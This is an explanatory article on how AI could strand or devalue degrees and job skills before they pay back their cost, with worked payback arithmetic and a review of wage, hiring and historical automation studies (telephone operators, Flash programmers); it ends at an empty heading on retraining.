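# Stranded human capital: when AI devalues skills and education before they have paid off

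## What it means for a skill or a degree to be stranded

Human capital is the economists' term for the skills, knowledge and experience that raise what a person can earn, seen as the result of past investment. A student pays fees and gives up several years of wages, and in return expects higher pay for the rest of a working life. The standard account goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1962 paper *Investment in Human Capital* treated schooling, on-the-job training and even medical care as investments in people. His 1964 book *Human Capital* grew out of an attempt to estimate the rate of return on a high-school or college education. In an entry for the online library Econlib, Becker put forgone income at about three-fourths of what a US college education costs students and their families.

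The word "stranded" comes from the economics of energy. A coal-fired power plant built to run for forty years is stranded if, ten years in, a carbon tax or cheap solar power cuts its income so much that the company can't recover the cost of building it. *Introduction to Special Issue* (Caldecott), a survey of how different professions use the term, notes that past technological revolutions stranded human capital along with machinery. *Stranded human and produced capital in a net-zero transition* (Mercure, Chester and colleagues, 2021) estimates that human capital makes up 77% of the value of all capital in the world economy, and that it turns over slowly, with an average working life of about 38 years.

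A degree resembles the power plant in that nobody can undo the investment and get the money back. Otherwise the graduate is in a worse position than the plant's owner. The owner can sell the plant, if only for scrap, or pledge it to a bank. Human capital, Becker wrote, "cannot be sold and is rather poor collateral on loans". An investor can also hold small stakes in fifty plants, while most people train for one occupation at a time. (Becker did think that economists overdo the point about borrowing: an eighteen-year-old who wanted a loan to buy machinery for a new firm wouldn't get easy terms either.)

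### The definition

Human capital is stranded when its market value has fallen so far, after the investment was made, that the remaining earnings no longer cover its cost. "Remaining" needs some care, because a person who has worked for a few years has already recovered part of the cost. Let C be the cost, E the extra pay the person has collected so far, and R the extra pay still to come, all converted to their value on graduation day at some rate of interest. When the person invested, E + R looked likely to reach at least C. Stranding means that after the fall

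E + R < C.

R is the extra pay from the best use of the skill still open to the person, whether in the original occupation or another, minus any cost of retraining. *Stranded Assets in the Transition to a Carbon-Free Economy* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2019) sets the same condition in the energy literature, where assets are stranded only if it is costly or impossible to shift the underlying capital to productive use elsewhere. If a translator loses that occupation but her French leads to an equally well-paid job in export sales, her investment in French is not stranded.

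Human capital is devalued when it is worth less than its owner expected, even if it still pays back its cost. Every stranded degree is therefore devalued, but a devalued degree that still pays back its cost is not stranded.

### A degree in numbers

If a four-year degree costs $55,000 a year, including forgone pay, and the interest rate is 4%, the total cost with interest is about $233,600 on graduation day. If the degree then adds $25,000 a year to the graduate's pay for 40 years, the extra pay totals $1 million, but its value on graduation day is about $494,800 because later money is worth less than earlier money. The payback time, the number of working years before the extra pay covers the cost with interest, is about 12 years.

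The example works out to a return of about 9.6% a year, on terms a little worse than the typical American ones. CNBC's *College is worth the money for most graduates, new Fed research finds* reports that the New York Fed's figures for 2024 show a median return of 12.5% on a total cost of around $180,000.

Suppose the premium drops five years after graduation, when the graduate has collected extra pay worth about $111,300. If it drops by 60%, to $10,000 a year, the degree is worth about $264,700. The graduate loses $230,100 of expected value but still breaks even after 28 years, so the degree is devalued but not stranded. If the premium drops by 80%, to $5,000 a year, the degree is worth about $188,000 and is stranded, because the graduate never recovers about $45,600 of its cost. The threshold for stranding is a drop of about 68%, though it depends on when the drop happens.

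| When the premium falls | Extra pay collected by then | Fall needed to strand the degree |
|---|---|---|
| At graduation | $0 | 53% |
| After 5 years | $111,300 | 68% |
| After 10 years | $202,800 | 89% |
| After 12 years | $234,600 | No fall is large enough |

So it takes a severe fall to strand a degree with a healthy return, even for someone who has just left university. A much smaller fall can strand a degree that barely paid to begin with. If the same education added only $13,000 a year, it would be worth about $257,300 on graduation day, and a 12% fall after year five would strand it.

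The fall also has to last, since R is a forecast until the career is over. According to Becker's Econlib entry, US college graduates earned almost 60% more than high-school graduates in the 1960s and less than 50% more in the 1970s, a drop that led the economist Richard Freeman to publish *The Overeducated American* in 1976. In the 1980s the premium rose above 65%, so it would have been premature to conclude in 1976 that the class of 1970 had stranded degrees.

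### Whether the fall has to come as a surprise

Definitions of stranded assets differ on whether the loss must be unexpected. Van der Ploeg and Rezai require an unanticipated change. Caldecott reports that the most widely used definition covers "unanticipated or premature" losses, which can include losses that somebody foresaw.

For education the looser wording fits better. If students knew that the premium would collapse, those who study for the money would not enroll, and few degrees would be stranded. But students who know only that it might collapse can still have good reason to enroll. In the example, a student who cares only about the average result should enroll even if the chance of the 80% fall is as high as 85%, though most people dislike risk and would have a lower cutoff. If the fall then happens, that student's degree is stranded, even though the student saw the fall as the most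 likely outcome and made a sensible choice. Stranding requires a result worse than the average that justified the investment.

*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (Kuhle, 2026) models how people can fail to recover what they spend on education even when technology and wages turn out as they expected. A person with skill y earns A·e^(cy), where A is a baseline and c measures how strongly technology multiplies skill. Skill follows a bell curve, and spending on education raises a person's expected skill. Because pay rises exponentially with skill, a few very high earners pull mean pay well above the median, and someone who maximizes expected pay bases the decision on the mean. In the case Kuhle solves, the best outlay equals c times mean earnings. As c approaches 1, that outlay exceeds what the median person earns, so more than half the population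 never recovers the cost, even though everyone knew the odds and chose the best outlay.

The real economy looks far from that limit. The result requires c to exceed the ratio of median to mean earnings. Kuhle's figures for US households in 2024 are a median of $83,000 and a mean of $121,000, a ratio of 0.69. Using IQ as a proxy for skill, Kuhle estimates c at about 0.058 for that year. IQ points may be a poor match for the model's units of skill, but the estimate is less than a tenth of what the result requires.

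The model still helps define stranding, because nothing in it loses value. Some people in it fail to recover the cost of their education, but only because they drew a low outcome from a distribution they knew about, so it would be wrong to call their education stranded.

Abel and Deitz (2025), in *When College Might Not Be Worth It*, found that a degree does not appear to have paid off for at least a quarter of US college graduates in recent decades. CBS News gives that group's return as 2.6% a year, which would not cover the 4% interest in the example. Any count of degrees stranded by AI has to allow for this baseline, because many of the degrees that fail to pay off in 2026 would have failed to do so without AI.

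### Hard cases

A person who finished the example's degree at 22 and is now 50 recovered its cost about 16 years ago. If the premium now falls by 80%, this person loses extra pay worth about $187,700 at today's value, but under the definition nothing is stranded. That seems harsh, and it is a good reason not to use stranding to measure hardship. Mercure and colleagues instead scale the loss by how far the worker is from planned retirement, to reflect how much of the expected return was still to come. By their measure, a 50-year-old has a real loss and a 64-year-old hardly any. This measure is better for deciding who needs help, but the payback test is the right one for the narrower claim that an education didn't pay for itself. The payback test also applies to each investment separately, so the 50-year-old's degree has paid off, but a specialist qualification from age 46 may not have.

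A worker who keeps their job but takes a pay cut can also have stranded human capital. Job-loss statistics would miss this case because it involves no layoff or unemployment. Conversely, if a programmer loses a job and finds another at the same pay two months later, their skill has kept its value despite the period of unemployment.

A degree can also be stranded while the graduate's pay rises. Suppose graduates earn $75,000 and everyone else earns $50,000, and ten years later the figures are $80,000 and $75,000. The gap has shrunk from $25,000 to $5,000, the same 80% fall that stranded the degree in the earlier example. Becker was explicit that the return depends on the absolute difference in income between people who differ only in their investment. If the figures had instead risen to $140,000 and $100,000, the graduate's lead would have fallen from 50% to 40% but grown to $40,000, and the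 degree would have gained value unless its cost was rising too. Much of the research on education reports percentage premiums, so a falling premium in those studies doesn't necessarily mean a falling return.

Skills that people build through low-paid early work are the hardest to account for, because no bill records what they cost. Becker argued that in a competitive labor market, trainees pay for general training, which is useful to many employers, by accepting lower wages than they could get elsewhere. A junior who takes $45,000 a year for three years when another employer would have paid $60,000 has invested $15,000 a year, or $45,000 in total, plus interest. AI can strand that investment just as it can strand a degree. A skill someone picked up on the job without giving up any pay has no cost to recover, so AI can devalue it but not strand it.

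### Fading skills and future students

Stranding is closely related to deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they stop using it. A worker with stranded skills may be as good as ever at something that no longer pays much. In deskilling, the ability itself decays, and its price may even go up as fewer people have it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), for instance, models how firms preserve human skill that they may need when an AI system fails.

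The other is what the next generation should study. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models an education planner who sees that AI makes certain skills easier to teach but doesn't fully account for how it will lower the wages those skills earn. The planner's students haven't yet paid for their education, so they can still avoid the cost. If everyone knew from the start that the example's degree would add only $10,000 a year, it would be worth about $197,900 against a cost of $233,600, and a school-leaver should turn it down on financial grounds. Someone who already has the degree should still use it, because the money is spent either way and $10,000 a year is better than nothing. Advice to applicants is therefore a poor guide to how much existing graduates have lost.

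### The three premises

The argument that AI will strand human capital on a large scale rests on three premises. The first is that AI lowers the pay that skills bring, substantially and for long enough to matter. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects this effect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any cognitive task a human can do. The second premise is that pay falls faster than people can change skills, since workers who can move easily into equally well-paid work keep most of what they invested. The third is that the loss falls on uninsured workers, since there is no real market in which a 22-year-old can insure the future value of a degree.

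## Whether AI lowers the pay that skills and degrees bring

For much of the twentieth century, education paid well because technology raised the demand for skilled workers faster than schools and universities could supply them. In 1974 the economist Jan Tinbergen described this as a race between education and technology. Korinek argues that AGI would end the race. By definition, AGI could do the analysis and problem-solving that universities train people for, so employers would have little reason to pay graduates extra for that work.

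He also expects degrees to lose much of their signaling value. A degree from a well-regarded university helps employers guess how good a worker the graduate will be, but they have less need to guess when a machine does the cognitive work.

In his simplest model, output depends on ordinary capital and on the sum L + M, where L is human labor and M is machines that can do everything people do. Because machines can replace people one for one, wages fall as firms build more machines. The model doesn't separate graduates from other workers, but a general fall in pay still lowers the return on a degree, which depends on the absolute gap in income. If all pay halved, graduates would keep the same percentage lead, but the $25,000 premium in the earlier degree example would shrink to $12,500. This 50% fall is just short of the 53% that would strand the degree at graduation.

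Korinek lists eight reasons why some people would still have jobs after AGI. He regards four as temporary:

- Firms need time to build and install the machines.
- Some know-how, such as how to restore antique clocks, exists mostly in people's heads.
- Customers may not trust machines.
- The law requires a human in some roles, such as judge or company officer.

The other four could last longer. People may want human therapists and childcare workers, human athletes and dancers, and human clergy, and someone has to judge whether AI systems act in line with human values. But he thinks AI may eventually erode many of these niches too. Even if their professions survive, he expects some doctors and lawyers to become a "human veneer" for AI advice, paid more for their license than for their expertise.

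Some economists object that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines are better at every task, there is still a gain from having people do the tasks at which they are least far behind. Korinek accepts this but points out that it doesn't determine what people earn. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at something, yet the combustion engine destroyed much of their economic value. The analogy shows that such a collapse is possible, not that it will happen to people. But even if people always have a comparative advantage in something, it may not be in the work they trained for. A tax lawyer whose comparative advantage shifted to childcare would still have work but would lose the return on law school.

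### When AI takes over part of a job

AI in late 2026 falls short of AGI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still do some parts of an expert's job much better than others. So the evidence to date is about how pay changes when a machine takes over part of a job.

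The economists Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it takes over, whereas the usual view is that it reduces the demand for workers and so lowers both. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left accounting clerks with the harder reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and over about four decades pay rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training, and left counting and stocking. Their pay fell by 13% and employment grew by 175%.

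To see whether this holds more widely, Autor and Thompson followed 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialized the words in its description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18%, and pay fell in proportion when the requirement fell. Workers' skills can therefore become stranded even while employment in their occupation is growing quickly, as the inventory clerks' case suggests.

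It also means that AI exposure, the degree to which AI can do or help with an occupation's tasks, is a poor guide to pay by itself. Autor and Thompson expect coding tools to relieve senior engineers of routine work and raise their pay. For junior engineers, writing basic code is the expert part of the job, so the same tools should lower their pay, though more people may enter the field. If AI weakens doctors' near-monopoly on diagnosis, doctors may lose income and nurse practitioners may gain. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model how productivity gains raise an occupation's pay while the growing number of people able to do the work lowers it.

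Autor and Thompson disagree with Korinek partly about timing. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050, and they take seriously a future in which human labor loses all its scarcity value.

### The return to a year of schooling

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI has lowered the value of education. It separates codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from practice-based knowledge, the judgment people gain from experience on the job. Schooling mostly supplies codified knowledge.

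The model adds a worker's own codified knowledge, E, to the machine's, M, and treats the sum as a single input. If one worker has 12 units and another has 10, the first has a 20% lead. If a machine gives each of them 10 more, the totals are 22 and 20, and the lead falls to 10%. Both may earn more, but the percentage gap in their pay shrinks. Each extra unit of codified knowledge also adds less than the last, so the dollar gap shrinks too, unless demand for the occupation's output rises enough to offset this.

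In the model, AI affects the value of experience in two opposing ways. If judgment and codified knowledge complement each other, judgment becomes more valuable when AI makes codified knowledge easier to get, especially early in a career, when people learn fastest. But some experience consists of routines tied to older technology, and AI makes those routines obsolete.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested this on about 656,000 pay records from the US government's Current Population Survey, covering 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction laborers and waiters. By comparing workers within the same occupation, they estimated each group's return to schooling (the percentage by which pay rises with one more year of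 education) before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The return fell from 7.5 to 6.9 log points in the exposed occupations (for small differences, one log point is about 1%) and stayed at 1.7 in the least exposed. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated effect was 0.55 log points, with a standard error of 0.19. The gap between the two groups' returns had been steady before the release and shrank by about 0.9 log points in the first year after it.

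The return to an additional year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years into their careers, barely changed at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 log points at 25 years. The evidence for the late-career fall is weaker, because there are signs that it began before ChatGPT, and it starts later in more flexible versions of the analysis.

A higher return to early experience widens the pay gap between beginners and people with a few years of practice, without necessarily raising beginners' pay. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earns 3.2 log points less than they otherwise would. If their fitted curve holds at the start of a career, the shortfall for a new graduate is about 6 log points, though that graduate can also expect faster raises.

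### How large the effect is

At this rate, the pay premium for four years of college falls by about 2.2 log points from about 30, or about 7.3%. If the premium in the degree example were 7.3% smaller from graduation on, it would drop from $25,000 to about $23,200 a year, and the payback time would grow from about 12 years to 13. The degree would lose about $36,000 of its value but would still return almost twice its cost.

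A 7.3% cut in the extra pay a degree brings would strand few degrees. Under the example's assumptions, a degree has to raise pay by about $11,800 a year to recover its cost, so the cut would strand only those that would otherwise have raised it by between $11,800 and about $12,700.

Comparing pay only within occupations may understate the loss, because a degree also helps people get into better-paid occupations. If AI closed those occupations to new graduates, the loss could be much larger than 7.3%.

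The estimate is fairly stable across most of the checks that Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran:

| Version of the analysis | Change in the return to a year of schooling (log points) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 |
| Without computer and mathematical occupations | −0.49 |
| Different measure of AI exposure | −0.42 |
| Same pay cap in every year | −0.53 |
| Census averages at face value for top earners | −0.09 |
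| False release date of January 2020 | −0.02 |

The −0.09 is probably too small because of how the survey records very high pay. Until early 2023 it recorded any weekly pay above $2,884.61 as exactly that amount, and it then began switching to an average for top earners. This affects 11.5% of records in the exposed occupations and 0.7% in the least exposed. Taking the new averages at face value makes all top earners in a given month appear to earn the same, which erases any effect of schooling among them. But the main estimate relies on an assumption about the unobserved pay, namely that the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve once the analysis accounts for workers' characteristics.

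Levy Yeyati and colleagues also warn that if firms became choosier about beginners after 2022, those who still got jobs may be unusually able, which would distort the estimates for early careers. They add that schooling may pay partly because it signals ability. If AI helps firms find out sooner how productive someone is, the return to schooling could fall even though what people learned is just as useful.

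Some evidence suggests that signals of skill, such as education and work history, now count for less in hiring. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs. They used each freelancer's profile, including education, work history, ratings and hourly rate, to predict how many contracts that person would win, and measured how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the weight of everything except price fell by about 7.8% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, relative to work with no exposure. The weight of price rose by about 1.1%, and clients shifted toward cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may have concluded that AI evens out the quality of the work they receive.

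A 7.8% fall in predictive weight doesn't mean pay fell by 7.8%, though. Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile and hourly rate only as it stood in March 2026, so they can't tell how rates changed. Their data also leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts by then.

### Studies that point the other way

*The effect of artificial intelligence technology on the returns to human capital*, a 2026 working paper by Absawy, uses the same US survey and reports a rising education premium. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suspect that this result reflects the 2023 switch in how the survey caps pay. The switch raised the recorded pay of top earners, who tend to be highly educated and to work in exposed occupations, so an analysis that ignored it could show a rising premium when there was none. This explanation is plausible, but it is unclear how much of Absawy's result it accounts for.

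The best-known null result comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. According to a revised abstract of the 2025 paper, the result also holds for early-career jobs and heavy chatbot users.

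A shortfall of 3.2 log points would lie outside the Danish range, but the two studies measure different things. The Danish study estimates the effect of adopting chatbots. If AI lowers the market price of translation, translators who don't use chatbots also earn less, and a comparison of users with non-users would not show this loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that studies based on adoption have trouble capturing such market-wide effects. Average earnings can also stay flat while the premium for schooling shrinks, if other workers gain. The Danish result is still strong evidence against a large, general fall in pay in the first two years.

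### The college premium as a whole

The overall college premium in the United States has clearly fallen. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín use the same survey data in a paper whose abstract the economist Tyler Cowen posted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). They report that the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, or about 8%. They link roughly 28% of that drop, or a little over 2% of the premium, to AI exposure, but they don't claim that AI caused even that part. Cowen doesn't think AI is driving the decline.

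The college wage premium had stopped growing long before ChatGPT. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?*, it doubled from 39% in 1980 to 79% in 2000 and then stagnated. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve generative AI. They argue that new technologies need skilled workers at first and fewer of them as the technologies age. The pace of new technology picked up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s, so in their model the college premium starts to fall in the 2010s. The premium recovered after the 1970s, so four years of decline don't prove a lasting loss.

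### Beginners

The evidence of harm is strongest for people at the start of their careers. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared occupations within knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and professional services. In official data, median hourly pay in occupations with high exposure to AI (the 90th percentile) had fallen 4.9% by 2025 relative to those with low exposure (the 10th percentile), with no detectable change in employment. Pay in job advertisements, which reacts sooner, was down 8.7% by 2026.

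Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell by about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear effect for senior positions. The fall also affected junior workers over 40, which suggests that rank matters more than age. Workers in exposed occupations also moved to new employers less often, and employers gained more power to set wages. Some of the lost pay may therefore reflect weaker bargaining power rather than less useful skills.

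Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the effect mainly in hiring rather than pay, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go, and base pay did not adjust in the same way.

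The pattern fits the idea that AI competes with codified knowledge. Young workers' employment fell where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mainly complements human work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap narrows when they account for education levels, some of it predates ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's data.

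The two studies differ on whether employers cut beginners' pay or employed fewer of them, and neither matches Autor and Thompson's prediction that lower entry pay might come with more hiring. A fall in hiring can strand a degree just as a pay cut can. If a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and takes one that pays $20,000 less, the degree brings in that much less each year, even if programmers who do get hired earn as much as before.

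## Whether people can change skills in time

An occupation can lose many of its jobs without much harm to the people in it if the decline is slow. Suppose its graduates each work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. About 2.5% retire each year, so if nobody new enters, the workforce shrinks by a quarter in ten years without anyone leaving early. School-leavers notice the lack of openings and study something else. Because the supply of workers falls along with demand, pay can stay steady, and those already in the occupation can keep recovering the cost of their degrees.

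A sudden decline leaves no time for this. In the degree example, payback takes 12 years, so at any time about 30% of those graduates (12 of the 40 year groups) have not yet recovered their costs. If demand collapses within a year or two, their degrees are stranded unless they can find other work that pays nearly as well.

### Four speeds of automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how the speed of automation affects pay. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking.

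In Korinek and Suh's model, pay depends on whether labor stays scarce relative to capital, which includes machines and computers. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, labor is scarce as long as capital per worker, in the model's units, is above Φ/(1 − Φ). That threshold is 4 when machines can do 80% of tasks and 19 when they can do 95%. If automation advances faster than the economy builds up capital, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until some of them compete directly with machines. Pay then falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work, even though some tasks can still be done only by people. With the model's starting values, pay falls by about 64%.

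The table applies their four scenarios to someone who finishes the example's degree in year 0, assuming that a collapse in pay wipes out the whole graduate premium.

| Scenario | What happens to pay | The graduate from year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Rises roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year | Recovers the cost in 12 years |
| Full automation in 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses some time after year 14 | Has recovered the cost, but people who graduate five years later have not |
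| Full automation in 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years | Has recovered about 30% of the cost |
| Bout of automation | Collapses about as early, then starts to recover around year 9 | Recovers the cost in about 21 years if the full premium returns in year 9 |

The 5-year and 20-year figures are assumptions taken from a forecast that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The wage data up to 2026 show nothing like a collapse. But pay also rises for years in the 20-year scenario, so early data can't rule that scenario out.

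The results depend heavily on the assumption about the premium, which the four scenarios can't test because they include only one uniform kind of labor. If all pay fell by 64%, the graduate premium would shrink from $25,000 to about $8,900. In the five-year scenario, the graduate from year 0 would narrowly fail to recover the cost, and someone who graduated a year earlier would just break even. A general collapse in pay would be a disaster for workers, but it would strand the degrees of only the most recent graduates. The losses would reach everyone within 12 years of graduation only if AI eliminated the premium.

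Korinek and Suh cover that case briefly in an extension where workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once automation passes a worker's level, their human capital is "fully devalued", and the loss is greatest for those who had the most. But the extension takes skills as given and doesn't link them to education, so it doesn't show whether graduates lose their advantage early or late. The ranking of tasks by computing power suggests that some graduates would lose it early. A machine needs almost no computing power for arithmetic but a lot to walk over uneven ground, so automation might reach an accountant before a roofer.

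The recovery in the fourth scenario is also a recovery for labor in general. If the graduate never trained for the tasks still left to people in year 9, the degree stays stranded even though wages are rising.

### When displaced workers give up

Workers in Korinek and Suh's model move between tasks instantly. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when moving takes time. It holds the total amount of automation fixed and varies only the speed.

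Firms eventually automate a share ī of all jobs along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If κ is the speed of adoption, job losses peak at īκ/4 of the workforce per year. If firms eventually automate 20% of jobs, the peak is 1% of the workforce per year at κ = 0.2 and 3% at κ = 0.6.

People who lose their jobs retrain and look for work until they either find a job that AI can't do, at a rate ρ that depends on training programs and other institutions, or give up and leave the labor force for good, at a rate μ. The chance that someone eventually gives up is μ/(ρ + μ). If ρ is 0.5 a year and μ is 0.05, one person in eleven gives up. If μ rises to 0.25, one in three does.

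In the model, fast adoption raises μ in two ways. When people lose jobs faster than the system can place them, queues lengthen and it seems less worthwhile to keep trying. When many retrained workers arrive at once, they push down pay in the jobs they hoped to get. Faster adoption therefore leads to higher peak unemployment and more permanent exits, even though the same number of people lose their jobs. Pay in the remaining jobs dips at first but ends up higher than under slow adoption because fewer people are left to do them, so judging only by the wages of people in work could make the fast transition look better.

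Anyone who gives up collects no more extra pay, so an education that hasn't yet recovered its cost is stranded.

Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as limited, but the equations don't contain a fixed number of places. The number of people who retrain each year is ρ times the size of the pool, so it doubles when the pool doubles. If μ were constant, the same share of people would give up at any speed. The main result therefore depends on the model's assumption about how strongly queues and low pay discourage people. With a fixed number of places, speed would matter even without that assumption, because people would wait longer and have more time to give up.

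Two simplifications make the baseline model's outlook too gloomy. The model ignores the extra demand for workers that comes from growing output, and Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this omission overstates permanent exit. It also assumes that no new kinds of work appear during the transition.

### Telephone operators

New kinds of work appeared when AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, automated its switchboards. Around 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. The technology dated from the 1880s, and automation took nearly a century nationally, as Feigenbaum and Gross describe in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). But smaller cities usually switched to dial telephones all at once.

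*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that automated their telephone exchanges at different times before 1940 with cities that didn't. After a city automated, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%. The next generation's employment rate didn't fall, because young women found work as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. The adjustment went less well in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

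Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to link census records ten years apart and follow the women who already worked as operators. Those over 25 whose city had switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than they would otherwise have been. Former operators of all ages who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators had found jobs within a year, many at lower pay.

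So the next generation adjusted within years, while many existing workers never fully recovered. The 5% probably understates their losses because it is based on each occupation's typical pay, which misses pay cuts within an occupation. The case shows that a fast change hurts the people already in an occupation. But because this was an entry-level job with high turnover, the case can't show whether they failed to recover a large investment.

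### Flash programmers

Programming in Adobe Flash, a set of tools for making web animations and games, took months or years to learn. In April 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced that the iPhone and iPad would not support Flash. Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied what followed on a large online freelance marketplace. Openings for Flash jobs fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, but hourly pay for Flash work didn't fall.

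Pay held up because programmers left Flash as fast as the jobs disappeared. Many started applying for other kinds of work while Flash jobs were still fairly plentiful, and newcomers avoided Flash, so the number of applicants per opening stayed roughly constant. In a survey of 186 former Flash developers, the most important way of learning a new skill was taking on projects that used it, well ahead of books and classes. Some accepted lower rates to get that work.

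Although the hourly rate did not change overall, some programmers lost work or pay. Horton and Tambe compared 1,397 programmers who had Flash experience with 1,342 similar ones who had none. After the announcement, the Flash group worked about 10% fewer hours, and someone who had worked only in Flash worked an estimated 20% fewer. The oldest third lost both pay and hours, while the youngest third, if anything, did slightly better than their peers.

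This is the best evidence against the premise that people can't change skills in time. Demand for a valuable technical skill mostly disappeared within five years, and most workers who had it switched to other skills without a pay cut. But the conditions were unusually good, because projects were short, employers risked little by hiring someone new to a skill, and demand was growing for many related skills. Horton and Tambe caution that other workers may have fewer options. If AI lowers the value of several programming skills at once, a programmer can't avoid the loss by switching from one of them to another.

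### What the next students learn

In both cases, newcomers avoided the declining work. With AI, schools may steer newcomers into it by favoring skills that AI makes easier to teach, as the planner in Peterson's model does. If AI also replaces those skills, the mismatch between what students learn and what employers pay for grows as AI spreads.

Programming is Peterson's main example, because AI tutors make it easier to learn to code while AI assistants take over routine coding. In one version of the model, basic coding skill becomes more useful and advanced skill keeps its value, but intermediate skill loses value. Schools that don't anticipate this steer students toward intermediate skill. Students who rely on AI may also develop less persistence, which they build by struggling with hard problems.

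The model depends on an overlap between the skills AI helps teach and the skills it can replace, and the evidence for that overlap is limited. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help in teaching various skills, then compared their answers with a ranking of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. Across 90 skills the rank correlation was 0.377, a moderate overlap. But a language model produced the ranking of replaceability, so the result reflects expectations, not observed changes in pay. Students can also choose which skills to learn, as the newcomers who avoided Flash did.

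### Who could get through a job loss

Some workers are much better placed to change jobs than others. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well the workers in an occupation could get through a job loss. It covers 356 occupations with 95.9% of the US workforce and has four parts:

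- savings and other assets that workers can quickly turn into cash, minus debts
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on those that are likely to grow
- how densely populated with workers the places are where the occupation's jobs are found
- the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to be better able to adapt to losing their jobs, with a correlation of 0.502 between exposure and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, such as software development, law and financial management. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in highly exposed occupations that rank in the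 bottom quarter for capacity. Most of these are clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86% of the workers in them are women.

The index is useful for judging who would suffer most from losing a job, but it's a poor guide to stranded human capital. Savings help a lawyer pay the mortgage during a long job search, but they don't restore the return on law school. Manning and Aguirre find little evidence that savings lead to better pay in the next job. An older workforce also lowers an occupation's score, even though younger workers are the least likely to have recovered the cost of their education.

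Highly educated people may also lose more when they are displaced, but the evidence is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their pay and high-school dropouts lost 3%. They also cite a Swedish study that found smaller losses among the better educated.

The index's measure of how well skills transfer, the part most relevant to stranding, relies on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. If AI shrinks the occupations workers would move into by more than the projections allow for, the scores are too high. The risk is greatest for professionals, because occupations that need similar skills tend to be exposed to the same AI systems. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence behind the index comes from local job losses, so the index works best when related occupations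 stay stable. If AI hits a whole cluster of occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than the workers' own characteristics.

### What retraining achieves

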